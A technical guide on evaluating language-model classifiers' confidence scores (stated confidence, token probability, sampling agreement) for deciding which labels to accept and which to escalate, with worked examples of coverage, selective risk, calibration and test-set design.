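# Testing a language-model classifier's confidence scores before using them to decide what to escalate

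## What an escalation policy needs from a confidence score

A language-model classifier is a general language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, prompted to assign each input one label from a fixed set. The prompt describes the labels and the rules for choosing among them. This approach is attractive largely because nobody has to train a new model for the task.

One common use is content moderation, where the input is a post or a video and the label records whether it breaks a rule. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, had their models answer with a single digit, which was 0 for no, 1 for yes, or one of two others when missing evidence or an unclear policy left the case open. Grading is similar. Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, used 2,100 decisions from Khan Academy, an online education provider, in which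 the classifier decided whether a student's conversation about a maths problem met one criterion of a rubric. Researchers also use language models to judge the answers of other models. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, needed to know whether pairs of answers to olympiad maths problems were equivalent. When numerical and symbolic checks could not settle it, they asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for what was in effect a label of "same" or "different".

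All such classifiers make mistakes. The three small models in Burleigh's test matched the majority of three expert annotators on 88% to 92% of decisions. Acting on every label lets all of these errors through, and having a person check every label limits a team to the speed of its reviewers, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*.

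An escalation policy determines which of a classifier's labels to accept and which items to escalate, meaning send to a second stage for a decision. The classifier gives each item a label and a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the label is right. The score may be a number the model writes out when asked (stated confidence), the probability it gave to the label token (token probability), or the share of repeated runs that give the same label (sampling agreement). If the score is at or above a threshold, the label stands and nobody looks at the item again. If it is below, the item is escalated. The second stage is a human reviewer for Bachar and colleagues and a larger model from the same family for Burleigh.

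A confidence score applies to the label the model chose. Many systems instead produce the probability of one particular class, so it is worth checking which kind of score a system gives. The production system described in *PinSieve* (2026), for example, scores the probability that content is low quality and passes items that fall below a threshold. When there are only two labels, a class probability *s* can be converted to a confidence by taking the larger of *s* and 1 − *s*, as Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) do in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*. An item with a 0.10 probability of being low quality is then a "no" with 0.90 confidence, the same as a "yes" at 0.90.

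### Coverage and selective risk

Two quantities describe what a threshold does. Coverage is the share of all items whose label the team accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted items only. For a threshold *t*:

coverage(*t*) = items with score ≥ *t* ÷ all items

selective risk(*t*) = wrong labels with score ≥ *t* ÷ items with score ≥ *t*

A team can compute coverage from the scores alone. Selective risk also depends on the true labels, so the team has to estimate it on a sample that people have carefully labelled.

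An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. Suppose that a team has 2,000 items with known correct labels, and that its classifier's scores take six values:

| Score | Items | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 55 |
| 0.90 | 350 | 35 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 27 |
| 0.70 | 70 | 21 |
| 0.60 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 156 |

The classifier is right on 1,844 of the 2,000 items, an accuracy of 92.2%. (With a further column for the accuracy in each row, this would be a reliability table.) If the team sets the threshold at 0.95, it accepts the top two rows, which hold 1,400 items and 58 errors. Coverage is 1,400 ÷ 2,000, or 70%, and selective risk is 58 ÷ 1,400, or 4.1%. The three highest thresholds compare as follows:

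| Threshold | Accepted items | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 3 | 15% | 1.0% |
| 0.95 | 1,400 | 58 | 70% | 4.1% |
| 0.90 | 1,750 | 93 | 87.5% | 5.3% |

A risk of 1.0% based on three errors is a rough estimate. An error rate is also ambiguous unless the report states its denominator. The 58 errors at the 0.95 threshold are 4.1% of the accepted items but only 2.9% of all items. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the second figure generalized risk and prefer it for comparing methods across many thresholds. The first figure, selective risk, is the relevant one for a team that has settled on one threshold and wants to know how far to trust an accepted label. The 58 errors are high-confidence errors, meaning wrong labels whose scores clear the threshold,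 so they are not sent to a second stage. Traub and colleagues describe such failures as "silent".

The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. In the example it has six points, one for each distinct score. It starts at 15% coverage and 1.0% risk and ends at 100% coverage and 7.8% risk, where the team accepts everything and selective risk equals the classifier's ordinary error rate. A team with a fixed error limit can use the curve to find the largest share of items the classifier can label within that limit. However, a stricter threshold is not guaranteed to lower the risk. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a large benchmark study, notes that accuracy among the retained items often rises with the threshold but does not always. If the curve is flat, escalating items adds work without making the accepted labels more accurate.

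The idea of letting a classifier decline a case is much older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the machine reading of printed characters as a statistical decision problem. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. He also considered a second criterion, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate, which is close to what a team with a limited number of reviewers wants today. He returned to the subject in 1970. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count both papers among the earliest studies and note that they assume the underlying distributions are fully known, which is never the case when labelling real text. They adopted the name "selective classification" for the field and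 described its central problem as the risk–coverage trade-off.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated when its values match observed accuracy, so that labels scored 0.90 are right 90% of the time. It discriminates when right labels get higher scores than wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A score can have either property without the other.

Researchers usually summarise calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which is zero when calibration is perfect. They group the items by score, take the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of items in its group. They usually summarise discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn right label has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect AUROC is 1, and chance would give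 0.5.

Suppose the classifier in the example had given all 2,000 of its labels a score of 0.922. Since 92.2% of the labels are right, the score equals the accuracy and the ECE is zero. But the score is useless for routing, because a threshold of 0.922 or lower accepts every label, at a risk of 7.8%, and any higher threshold escalates every label. Every wrong label ties with every right one, so the AUROC is 0.5.

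Alves and Vermeersch came close to this case with a real model. They compared several confidence scores for gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, on questions that came almost entirely from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.07, which tied for the lowest of any method, but its AUROC was only 0.57, and no threshold on it yielded accepted answers that were even 90% accurate. A small linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations had a worse ECE, 0.22, but an AUROC of 0.88, and with it they could accept 62.1% of the answers at 95% accuracy. A team choosing between these two scores by ECE would have picked stated confidence, even though it was useless for deciding which answers to accept. The experiment covered only one small model, so it can't settle whether a larger model would state more informative confidence.

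*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder example. Its three kinds of confidence signal had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, a difference well within sampling error. But the signal based on the consensus of the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between high-scored and low-scored items. The comparison is imperfect because each signal's pooled figures come from a different set of questions.

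The opposite extreme is a score that is always too low. If we subtract 0.30 from every score in the invented table, the 1,100 items at 0.95 move to 0.65 but are still right 95% of the time, so anyone who reads the score as a probability will be badly misled. The order of the items does not change, though. A threshold of 0.65 now accepts the same 1,400 items, with the same 58 errors, that a threshold of 0.95 accepted before. If the original score had ranked the items perfectly, with every right label above every wrong one, the lowered score would too.

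Real scores tend to err in the other direction. In the main experiment of Jiang and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b stated an average confidence of 79% in candidate answers, of which 52% were right. The scores still carried some information, with an AUROC of 0.72. The researchers then applied isotonic regression, a standard method that maps each score to the accuracy observed at that level on other data, without reversing the order of any two scores. On held-out answers, this cut the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 and left the AUROC unchanged. The method takes little effort, but it corrects only the scale of the scores. When they repeated the audit with gemma-4-31B-it, on maths and on biology questions, AUROC was 0.54 in one setting and 0.44 in the other. The lower figure means that right answers tended to have slightly lower scores than wrong ones, and no adjustment that preserves the order of the scores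 can correct that.

Discrimination is therefore the first thing to test in a score used for escalation. Calibration still matters when a team treats the threshold as a guaranteed accuracy, for example by setting it at 0.95 and expecting at least 95% of the accepted labels to be right. With a score as overconfident as gpt-oss-120b's, that threshold would let through far more errors than the team intended. A team that chooses its threshold from observed errors on labelled data does not need the scores to match actual accuracy. Burleigh selected thresholds this way and notes that the procedure requires no assumption about calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores.

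### The three requirements

An escalation policy works only if the classifier's errors are concentrated at low scores, the scores take enough distinct values to allow a choice of escalation threshold, and the second stage does better than the classifier on the items it receives.

A score that discriminates well concentrates errors among the low-scored items. In the invented example, the error rate rises from 1% among items scored 0.99 to 50% among items scored 0.60, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest-scored items finds mistakes in half of them. Alves and Vermeersch report that 19% of their model's answers were wrong overall. When they used the score from internal activations and held the accepted answers to 95% accuracy, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong. With the best of the scores they trained on the text alone, and the same accuracy target, only 24% were wrong. Reviewers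 of that second queue would do little better than if they checked answers at random, and they would have more answers to check because far fewer cleared the threshold.

Distinct scores matter because a threshold cannot separate items that share a value. Sun and colleagues note that if a team wants to accept its most confident 70% of cases but the scores take only a few values, there may be no threshold that selects 70%. The team in the invented example can accept exactly 70%, but nothing between 15% and 70%, because 1,100 items are tied at 0.95 and it must accept or escalate them together. Such clustering often comes with saturation, where nearly all scores lie at or near the top of the scale. Sun and colleagues also observe that recalibration does not help either, since a score that takes four values still offers only four thresholds after rescaling.

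The risk–coverage curve counts only accepted items, so a team can easily take the quality of the second stage for granted. But escalating an item does not by itself correct it. According to Burleigh, escalation yields savings only if the larger model is meaningfully more accurate than the small one *on the escalated cases* and the small model handles enough of the work to cover the cost of running both. A second stage that is excellent on average may be much less accurate on the cases it receives, because items with low scores tend to be the hard ones. All three small models that Burleigh tested reported lower confidence on decisions where the expert annotators had disagreed.

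## Ways to obtain a confidence score, and how they compare

In the invented example the scores were given, but a real team has to choose how to produce them. That choice affects how much each item costs to classify and how well the scores rank wrong labels below correct ones. A team can use stated confidence, token probability or sampling agreement on its own. With enough labelled data, it can also combine several of these signals in a small supervised model that predicts which labels are wrong.

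### Stated confidence

To get a stated confidence, a team adds a line to the prompt that asks for a number along with the label, and then reads the number out of the answer. This takes one call per item and works with any model that returns text. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, used the method to grade students' science answers. The model gave a yes/no verdict on whether an answer satisfied a rubric item, plus a confidence *c* from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

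confidence = (*c* − 1) ÷ 9

Rescaling a 1-to-10 score to run from 0 to 1 turns a 10 into 1, a 9 into 0.89 and a 5 into 0.44. This keeps the items in the same order, so it doesn't affect routing. It does affect the expected calibration error (ECE), because a 5 meant as an even chance is now counted as 44%. A scale from 0 to 100 avoids this problem and looks more precise, though models tend to use only a few of its values.

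The way a model is asked for its confidence can greatly change which questions it seems confident about. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* put the same questions to five small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family in three formats. One asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, and another for one of five phrases ranging from "certain" to "no idea". The third let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a pass. If all three formats measured the same thing, they would rank the questions in roughly the same order. The researchers decided in advance that this claim would require a rank correlation of at least 0.60 (1 means identical order, 0 means no relation). They found 0.13 between the number and the phrases, 0.25 between the phrases and the answer-or-pass format,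 and −0.07 between the number and the answer-or-pass format.

Part of the problem was that the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 answers, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little difference in ranking to compare. The formats also contradicted each other. In 26.8% of the cases where the model had stated at least 90, it passed when given the option. A model with a 90% chance of being right would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points from answering, so it should have answered. The largest of these models had 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent. A team should still treat the prompt's exact wording as part of the score and retest the score whenever it edits the prompt.

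Another choice is whether to ask for the confidence score before or after the label. Each token a language model writes depends on the text before it, so the score can take the written label into account only if it comes second. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, asked for the answer first and then a percentage. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used a second call that showed the model the question, the options and its own earlier answer, and asked it to pick one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain". This makes the score an explicit judgement of a finished answer, but doubles the number of calls. Neither study compared the possible orders, so they provide no evidence for preferring one.

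A team that wants control over its threshold should collect a score and apply the threshold in its own code, rather than tell the model to escalate when it is unsure. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer multiple-choice questions only if it was more than *T*% confident, for values of *T* from 0 to 100. GPT-4o declined more often as *T* rose, but its cutoff did not match *T*. On questions where its calibrated token probability was 80%, it declined about half the time when *T* was 46. The same prompt had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which declined fewer than 5% of questions until *T* reached 80. The researchers had to generate 20 paraphrases to find one that worked.

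### Token probability

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Providers that expose these numbers usually return the logarithms of the probabilities for the few most likely tokens, and the team converts them back. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues took the 20 most likely tokens at the position of the verdict and added up the probabilities of every variant of "yes", ignoring capitals, then did the same for "no". The score was the total for whichever verdict the model wrote. If "yes" has a probability of 0.90, "Yes" 0.05 and "no" 0.04, then a "yes" verdict gets a score of 0.95.

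This method also takes one call per item, and the model doesn't have to write anything extra. However, the labels need to differ in their first token. "Hate speech" and "hate symbols", for example, may start with the same token, and that token's probability wouldn't distinguish between them. Bachar and colleagues use single-digit labels, which avoid this problem.

Reasoning before the label can make the label token's probability a less reliable confidence score. After a model writes an argument for "yes", the token "yes" is likely to follow whether or not the argument is sound. When Bachar and colleagues prompted their models to reason first, confidence went up and calibration got worse, so they reported only results from direct answers. Stated confidence may be less sensitive to reasoning, at least in some models. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning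 effort, and the ECE of its stated confidence varied by no more than 0.009 on any dataset.

Recent papers give different impressions of how easy it is to get token probabilities. Bachar and colleagues requested the top 20 for every generated token from several GPT and Gemini models. Kumaran and colleagues obtained them for GPT-4o through OpenAI's chat interface. For DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model, accessed through a hosting company, they could get them only by allowing some randomness in the choice of tokens, with a sampling temperature of 0.7. (At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely token.) Cacioli, by contrast, describes such signals as needing access to the model's internals. Each account applies to particular models and settings at a particular time, and providers change their interfaces. Before designing a policy around token probabilities, a team should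 read the provider's current documentation for the exact model version and send a test request with its real settings, including any reasoning mode or structured output. A team running an open-weight model on its own hardware can always compute the probabilities.

Access to a model's token probabilities does not guarantee a useful confidence score. Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, into multiple-choice questions with four options, and computed the probability of the chosen option in the same way for each model. They report an AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o but only 0.62 for Gemma 3 27B.

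### Sampling agreement

For sampling agreement, the team runs the same prompt several times at a temperature above zero and accepts the most common label. The score is that label's share of the runs. If four of five runs return "yes", the label is "yes" and its score is 0.8. The method needs only text output, but each run requires a separate call. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used five runs, and *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* used ten. With two labels and five runs, the score can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. In the grading study, all five runs agreed on 89.5% of the items, so those items all scored 1.0 and the score could not distinguish between them.

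Agreement measures how consistent the model is, and a model can be consistently wrong. Cacioli ran Gemma 3 4B ten times on each of 2,000 trivia questions. It was right every time on 48.2% of them and wrong every time on 36.5%. On an open question, a model that doesn't know the answer may give several different wrong ones, and the low agreement reveals the problem. A yes/no classifier has only one wrong label to give, so ten wrong answers produce an agreement of 1.0, the same as ten right answers.

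Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for ten-run "self-consistency", but the score is the number of runs that gave the *correct* answer. Computing it requires the answer key, so the result doesn't show how well agreement between runs would work on new, unlabelled items.

### A supervised model trained on several signals

Since each signal captures different information, a team can train a model to weigh them. Bachar and colleagues call their signals "LLM performance predictors". From each answer they computed the highest label probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the entropy of the top five, which is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens. They added the classifier's stated confidence, both as a number and as a band from very low to very high. Two more signals recorded whether the classifier said that evidence was missing or that the policy was unclear.

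They then trained a ridge regression, a linear model that keeps its weights small, to predict whether the classifier's label was right. They converted its output into a probability and used that as the confidence score. The method needs one call per item, access to token probabilities, and labelled items for training, in addition to those used to set the threshold and test the result.

The study compared the combined score with each of the three token-probability measures alone. When only two labels have more than negligible probability, all three measures rank the items in nearly the same order. For most models, their AUROCs were within half a point of each other.

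The combined score had a higher AUROC than the best single measure for all seven classifiers tested on OpenAI's public dataset of 1,680 English texts, where each pairing of a text with a harm category counts as one item. The gain was smallest for GPT-4o (0.905 to 0.906) and largest for GPT-4o-mini (0.836 to 0.935). On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, AUROC rose for only three of nine classifiers, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite it fell from 0.752 to 0.683. The video results may be worse because the regression had only about 800 items to learn from, compared with about 3,500 in the text dataset, but the videos were also a harder task.

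Removing any one group of signals raised the policy's cost. On the texts, token probabilities mattered most for most models, and dropping stated confidence raised the cost by roughly 5% to 15%. So stated confidence adds some information that token probability lacks. The study didn't test stated confidence alone, so it doesn't show how well that would work for a team without token probabilities.

The reported savings are harder to believe because the cost formula counts the benefit of caught errors twice, first by leaving them out of the total and then by subtracting their cost. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the study reports a cost of $127 for accepting every label, $132 for the best single measure and $38 for the combined score. Accepting every label misses all 135 errors in the test set, so each missed error costs about $0.94. The researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of that,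 or $0.60. At that rate, reviewing the 148 items that the combined score escalated would cost about $89, more than the $38 reported for the whole policy.

If we count every review and every missed error once, the combined score costs close to the $127 of accepting everything, since its other reported results imply that it missed some 35 to 40 errors. The best single measure costs much more, because it escalated 331 items and spends about $200 on reviews alone. The combined score is therefore better for this model, but it hardly beats having no escalation. This is mostly because a review costs 64% as much as an error, so it pays for itself only when the label is at least 64% likely to be wrong.

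For the 2,000 items of the invented example, the number of calls would be:

| Method | Calls per item | Calls for 2,000 items | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, in the same answer | 1 | 2,000 | Text output |
| Stated confidence, in a second call | 2 | 4,000 | Text output |
| Token probability | 1 | 2,000 | Token probabilities |
| Sampling agreement, five runs | 5 | 10,000 | Text output, temperature above zero |
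| Sampling agreement, ten runs | 10 | 20,000 | Text output, temperature above zero |
| Supervised model on several signals | 1 | 2,000 | Token probabilities and labelled training items |

Sampling agreement requires extra calls, so it is worth using only if it ranks errors better than a score that requires one call. Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about whether it does.

### Stated confidence against sampling agreement

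Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence. They tested seven open-weight models, from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on three grading datasets: RiceChem (8,392 long answers to chemistry questions), SciEntsBank (10,804 short science answers) and Beetle (3,559 short answers about electric circuits). Averaged over models and datasets, the ECE was 0.166 for stated confidence, 0.229 for sampling agreement and 0.235 for token probability. Sampling agreement had a 38% higher ECE than stated confidence and needed five times as many calls.

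For routing, however, the study's other measures matter more. It reports AUROC and also coverage at 10% risk, the largest coverage that keeps selective risk at or below 10%. For the four large models, the averages were:

| Dataset | Score | AUROC | Coverage at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Stated confidence | 0.612 | 3.8% |
| | Token probability | 0.644 | 0.0% |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.563 | 0.0% |
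| SciEntsBank | Stated confidence | 0.639 | 31.0% |
| | Token probability | 0.657 | 19.8% |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.550 | 0.4% |
| Beetle | Stated confidence | 0.635 | 16.6% |
| | Token probability | 0.618 | 1.2% |
| | Sampling agreement | 0.539 | 0.1% |

Under a strict error limit, stated confidence allows the most automation on every dataset, but on RiceChem only 38 of every 1,000 answers could be automated. The large models were right about three quarters of the time there, so most of their correct verdicts would still go to a person. Token probability had the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets but allowed less automation. AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, while meeting a strict error limit depends on the answers with the highest confidence scores, and with token probability, enough of those were wrong to exceed the limit.

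*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, from October 2026, favours sampling agreement and advises against routing on stated confidence alone. Its pooled figures covered different questions for each signal, but on the 842 test questions for which all the signals were available, agreement kept its twofold lead over stated confidence in resolution, 0.064 against 0.032. It also had the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. (The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better.)

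Both studies found a worse ECE for agreement than for stated confidence. On those 842 questions, the ECE was 0.070 for agreement and 0.037 for stated confidence. The October study attributes the low figure for stated confidence to how little the scores varied. After calibration they stayed close to the overall accuracy, much like the constant score of 0.922 in the invented example.

The large ECE of sampling agreement in the grading study also has a simple cause. Agreement was 1.0 on 89.5% of items, 0.8 on 6.1% and 0.6 on 4.5%, so the average score was about 0.97, while the majority verdicts were right about 74% of the time. This gap of 0.23 accounts for essentially all of the ECE of 0.229. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores, whereas the October study first adjusted its scores using separate data. A similar adjustment would have removed most of the gap without changing how well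 agreement ranks items.

The choice of metric therefore partly explains why one study emphasized an advantage for stated confidence that the other calls misleading, but the studies also rank the methods differently. Averaging the grading study's AUROCs over all seven models gives 0.61 for both stated confidence and token probability, and 0.56 for sampling agreement. In the October study, sampling agreement is clearly the more informative signal.

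The task probably explains much of this. The graders chose between "yes" and "no", so a model that kept giving the same wrong answer looked as consistent as one that kept giving the right answer. The October study used factual questions and maths problems, where wrong answers can differ from one another. It also sampled ten answers instead of five, at a slightly higher temperature, which makes disagreement more likely to appear.

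Model size seems to matter too. For the three smaller models in the grading study, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.58, barely ahead of agreement at 0.57. For the four large models, stated confidence averaged 0.63 and agreement 0.55. The October study tested no models above 7 billion parameters, so its results may show stated confidence at its weakest.

The factor of two in resolution is a poor guide to what a team with one classifier and one task would see. The figures pool ten combinations of model and task, and the adjustment was made separately for each. In such a pool, a score can gain resolution by being higher for an easy task than for a hard one, which doesn't help a team with only one task. This should affect both signals, so it doesn't obviously favour agreement.

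Neither study varied the task, the number of runs and the model size separately, so the effect of each is unknown. The grading study is the closer match for a two-label classifier, and it gives little reason to run the classifier five times. Sampling looks more promising when there are many labels and the classifier's errors could spread over several of them. Both studies provide evidence against relying on stated confidence alone under a strict error limit, though only one draws that conclusion.

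### How a stated number relates to the model's internal signals

Since at least 2022, researchers have studied whether a model's own report of its confidence is informative. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) were optimistic, titling their paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback, such as GPT-4, could state confidence that was often better calibrated than their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried many ways of asking and found that miscalibration persisted. These papers shaped the common advice to ask the model for its confidence, but they studied earlier models and focused largely on calibration.

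Newer and larger models do somewhat better. In the grading study, the stated confidence of gpt-oss-120b had the lowest average ECE of any combination of model and method, 0.100, and an average AUROC of 0.668. The other large models averaged 0.157 and 0.615. An AUROC of 0.668 is still modest, and larger models did not improve every confidence score. Token probability had a higher ECE for the large models than for the small ones on two of the three datasets.

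Kumaran and colleagues compared the confidence that four models stated in a second call with the models' calibrated token probabilities. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and stated confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in all four models. But when the models were later given the option not to answer, each measure helped to predict which questions they would decline, even after accounting for the other.

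To see where the two scores come from, the researchers read the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B at the last token before its answer. A linear model on these activations explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. Adding either score to the activations did little to improve predictions of the other. They conclude that each score captures only part of the information in the model's internal state. That would explain why a regression combining the two can do better than either alone.

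Activations hold richer information, but they don't necessarily predict correctness better. In the same model, they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, against 0.62 for token probability. Cacioli found that activations did much better in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from the same family. That model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of its first answer token reached 0.701, and linear models trained on its activations reached as much as 0.837. The best of these used activations from the end of the answer, while Kumaran and colleagues used activations from before the answer began, which may account for some of the difference. Cacioli interprets results like these as a failure of readout, meaning that the model holds information about its errors that its stated confidence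 doesn't reflect.

If that is right, training should be able to improve the stated confidence. Cacioli fine-tuned the same model to state a confidence that matched how often it had answered a question correctly in ten runs. The planned experiment failed because it kept only questions the model usually got right, so it had almost no examples of low confidence. A second version, which Cacioli labels exploratory, included the other questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. But the model then gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

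The reward used in training also makes a large difference. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining several facts, under three different rewards. They then compared the stated confidence on questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong:

| What the training rewarded | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
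|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers and calibration | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Ranking right answers above wrong ones | 0.89 | 0.52 |

The version trained for calibration had by far the lowest expected calibration error on this kind of question, 0.05 compared with 0.24 for the version trained for ranking. But the 10% of answers in which it stated the highest confidence were right only 53.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the version trained for ranking. Rewarding only correct answers, a standard way to train models for maths and coding, did not improve the stated confidence and sometimes made it worse. On six other datasets, the accuracy of the most confident 10% of answers fell from 59.1% before this training to 52.6% after it.

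A team that uses a commercial model can't control this training and usually can't find out which rewards the provider used. A newer version may therefore give more accurate labels but less useful confidence scores, even with the same prompt.

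## Building the labelled test set

How well a confidence score works depends on the task, the prompt and the model version, so a team has to measure it on its own labelled data. The results apply to the live escalation policy only if the test set contains the same kinds of input as live traffic, in the same proportions. The simplest way to build such a set is to sample recent traffic at random, from a period long enough to include weekly and seasonal patterns.

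Public benchmarks do not meet this condition. Their builders often select items by how clear they are. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) used a version of a financial-news benchmark that keeps only the sentences on which all 16 annotators agreed, which leaves no ambiguous cases for testing a score. ChaosNLI has the opposite slant, because it was built from sentence pairs on which no more than three of five annotators had agreed. The model may also have seen a public benchmark during training.

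The team should run the test items through the exact model version, prompt and settings that it will deploy. Even the sampling temperature can change the measured accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical true/false test on which the model's chance of answering correctly at a temperature of 1 is spread evenly between one third and 1 across the questions. Its average accuracy is then 67%. At a temperature of 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, which is correct on 75% of the questions. Testing at the wrong temperature would therefore misstate the error rate in this example by about eight points.

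### Failed and unreadable scores

A call may return no usable score because the request times out, the model refuses to label an offensive text, or the answer contains a phrase instead of a number. These failures are rarely random, since refusals tend to involve sensitive content and timeouts tend to involve long inputs. A team that drops them from the test set may be testing the policy on easier inputs than it will receive in use.

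The team should count every input, including those that get no usable score, and decide where to send these failures, usually to the second stage after a fixed number of retries. If the classifier had returned no usable score for 50 further inputs in the invented example, coverage at the 0.95 threshold would be 1,400 ÷ 2,050, or 68.3%, instead of 70%. Selective risk would stay at 4.1%, because the policy accepts none of the failed inputs.

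Parsing errors that produce a valid number are harder to spot. If the parser expects a score from 0 to 100 and the model writes "0.95", the item gets a confidence below 1%. If the code replaces missing scores with a default confidence of 100%, none of those items are escalated. The test should therefore use the same parser and retry rule as the live system.

### Separate sets for development, threshold and final test

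A team needs to divide its labelled items into three sets. It uses the development set to write the prompt, compare confidence scores and train any supervised model that combines them. It uses the threshold set only to choose the threshold. It uses the final test set once, to estimate the finished policy's coverage and selective risk.

If a team uses one set for two of these jobs, its estimate of the risk will usually be too low. Suppose it tries ten prompts, each of which accepts 500 items with a true selective risk of 4%. It should expect 20 errors per prompt, but the counts will vary by chance. If the ten results were independent, the best prompt would have only 13 or 14 errors on average, an apparent risk of about 2.7%. In practice the prompts would share many of their errors, which makes the bias smaller. Choosing a threshold can cause the same bias, because a threshold that just meets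 the error limit on one set may have done so by luck.

Burleigh chose thresholds on the same 2,100 decisions used to report the results, which can make performance look better than it would be on new data. Burleigh checked for this bias with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts, chooses a threshold on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. This is a reasonable substitute for a separate test set when labels are scarce, but it can't remove the bias that arises if the team has already tuned the prompt on all five parts.

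If a team changes the prompt in response to the final result, the final test set becomes development data and the team needs a new one. The error limit determines how large the threshold and final test sets need to be, because a classifier with a low error rate can still produce a sample without errors.

### Oversampling and weighting

High-confidence errors are rare, so a random sample may contain too few to study. Suppose that the team in the invented example has scores for all 2,000 items but can afford only 600 labels. A random sample would include about 420 items scored 0.95 or higher, with about 17 errors among them. The team could instead divide the items by score and label a larger share of the high-scored ones. If each group has the error rate given earlier, the result, rounded to whole errors, would be:

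| Score | Items | Labelled | Errors found | Items each label represents | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 300 | 100 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 1,100 | 440 | 22 | 2.5 | 55 |
| 0.90 or lower | 600 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 33 | | 158 |

The raw error rate, 33 ÷ 600 or 5.5%, is misleading because the sample contains too few low-scored items. To correct it, the team multiplies each error by the number of items its label represents. This gives 158 ÷ 2,000, or 7.9%, close to the true 7.8%. Selective risk at the 0.95 threshold is (3 + 55) ÷ 1,400, or 4.1%. In general:

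estimated error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all items × error rate among its labelled items)

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this kind of estimate is unbiased as long as the team labels at least one item in every group and picks the items within each group at random. This holds however the team forms the groups and divides the labels among them.

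Oversampling makes some estimates more precise and others less precise. If the same proportions held in a much larger pool, the standard error of selective risk would fall from 0.97 percentage points with random sampling to 0.84. But the standard error of the overall error rate would rise from 1.1 points to 1.5, because the low-scored group contains most of the errors and gets only 60 labels.

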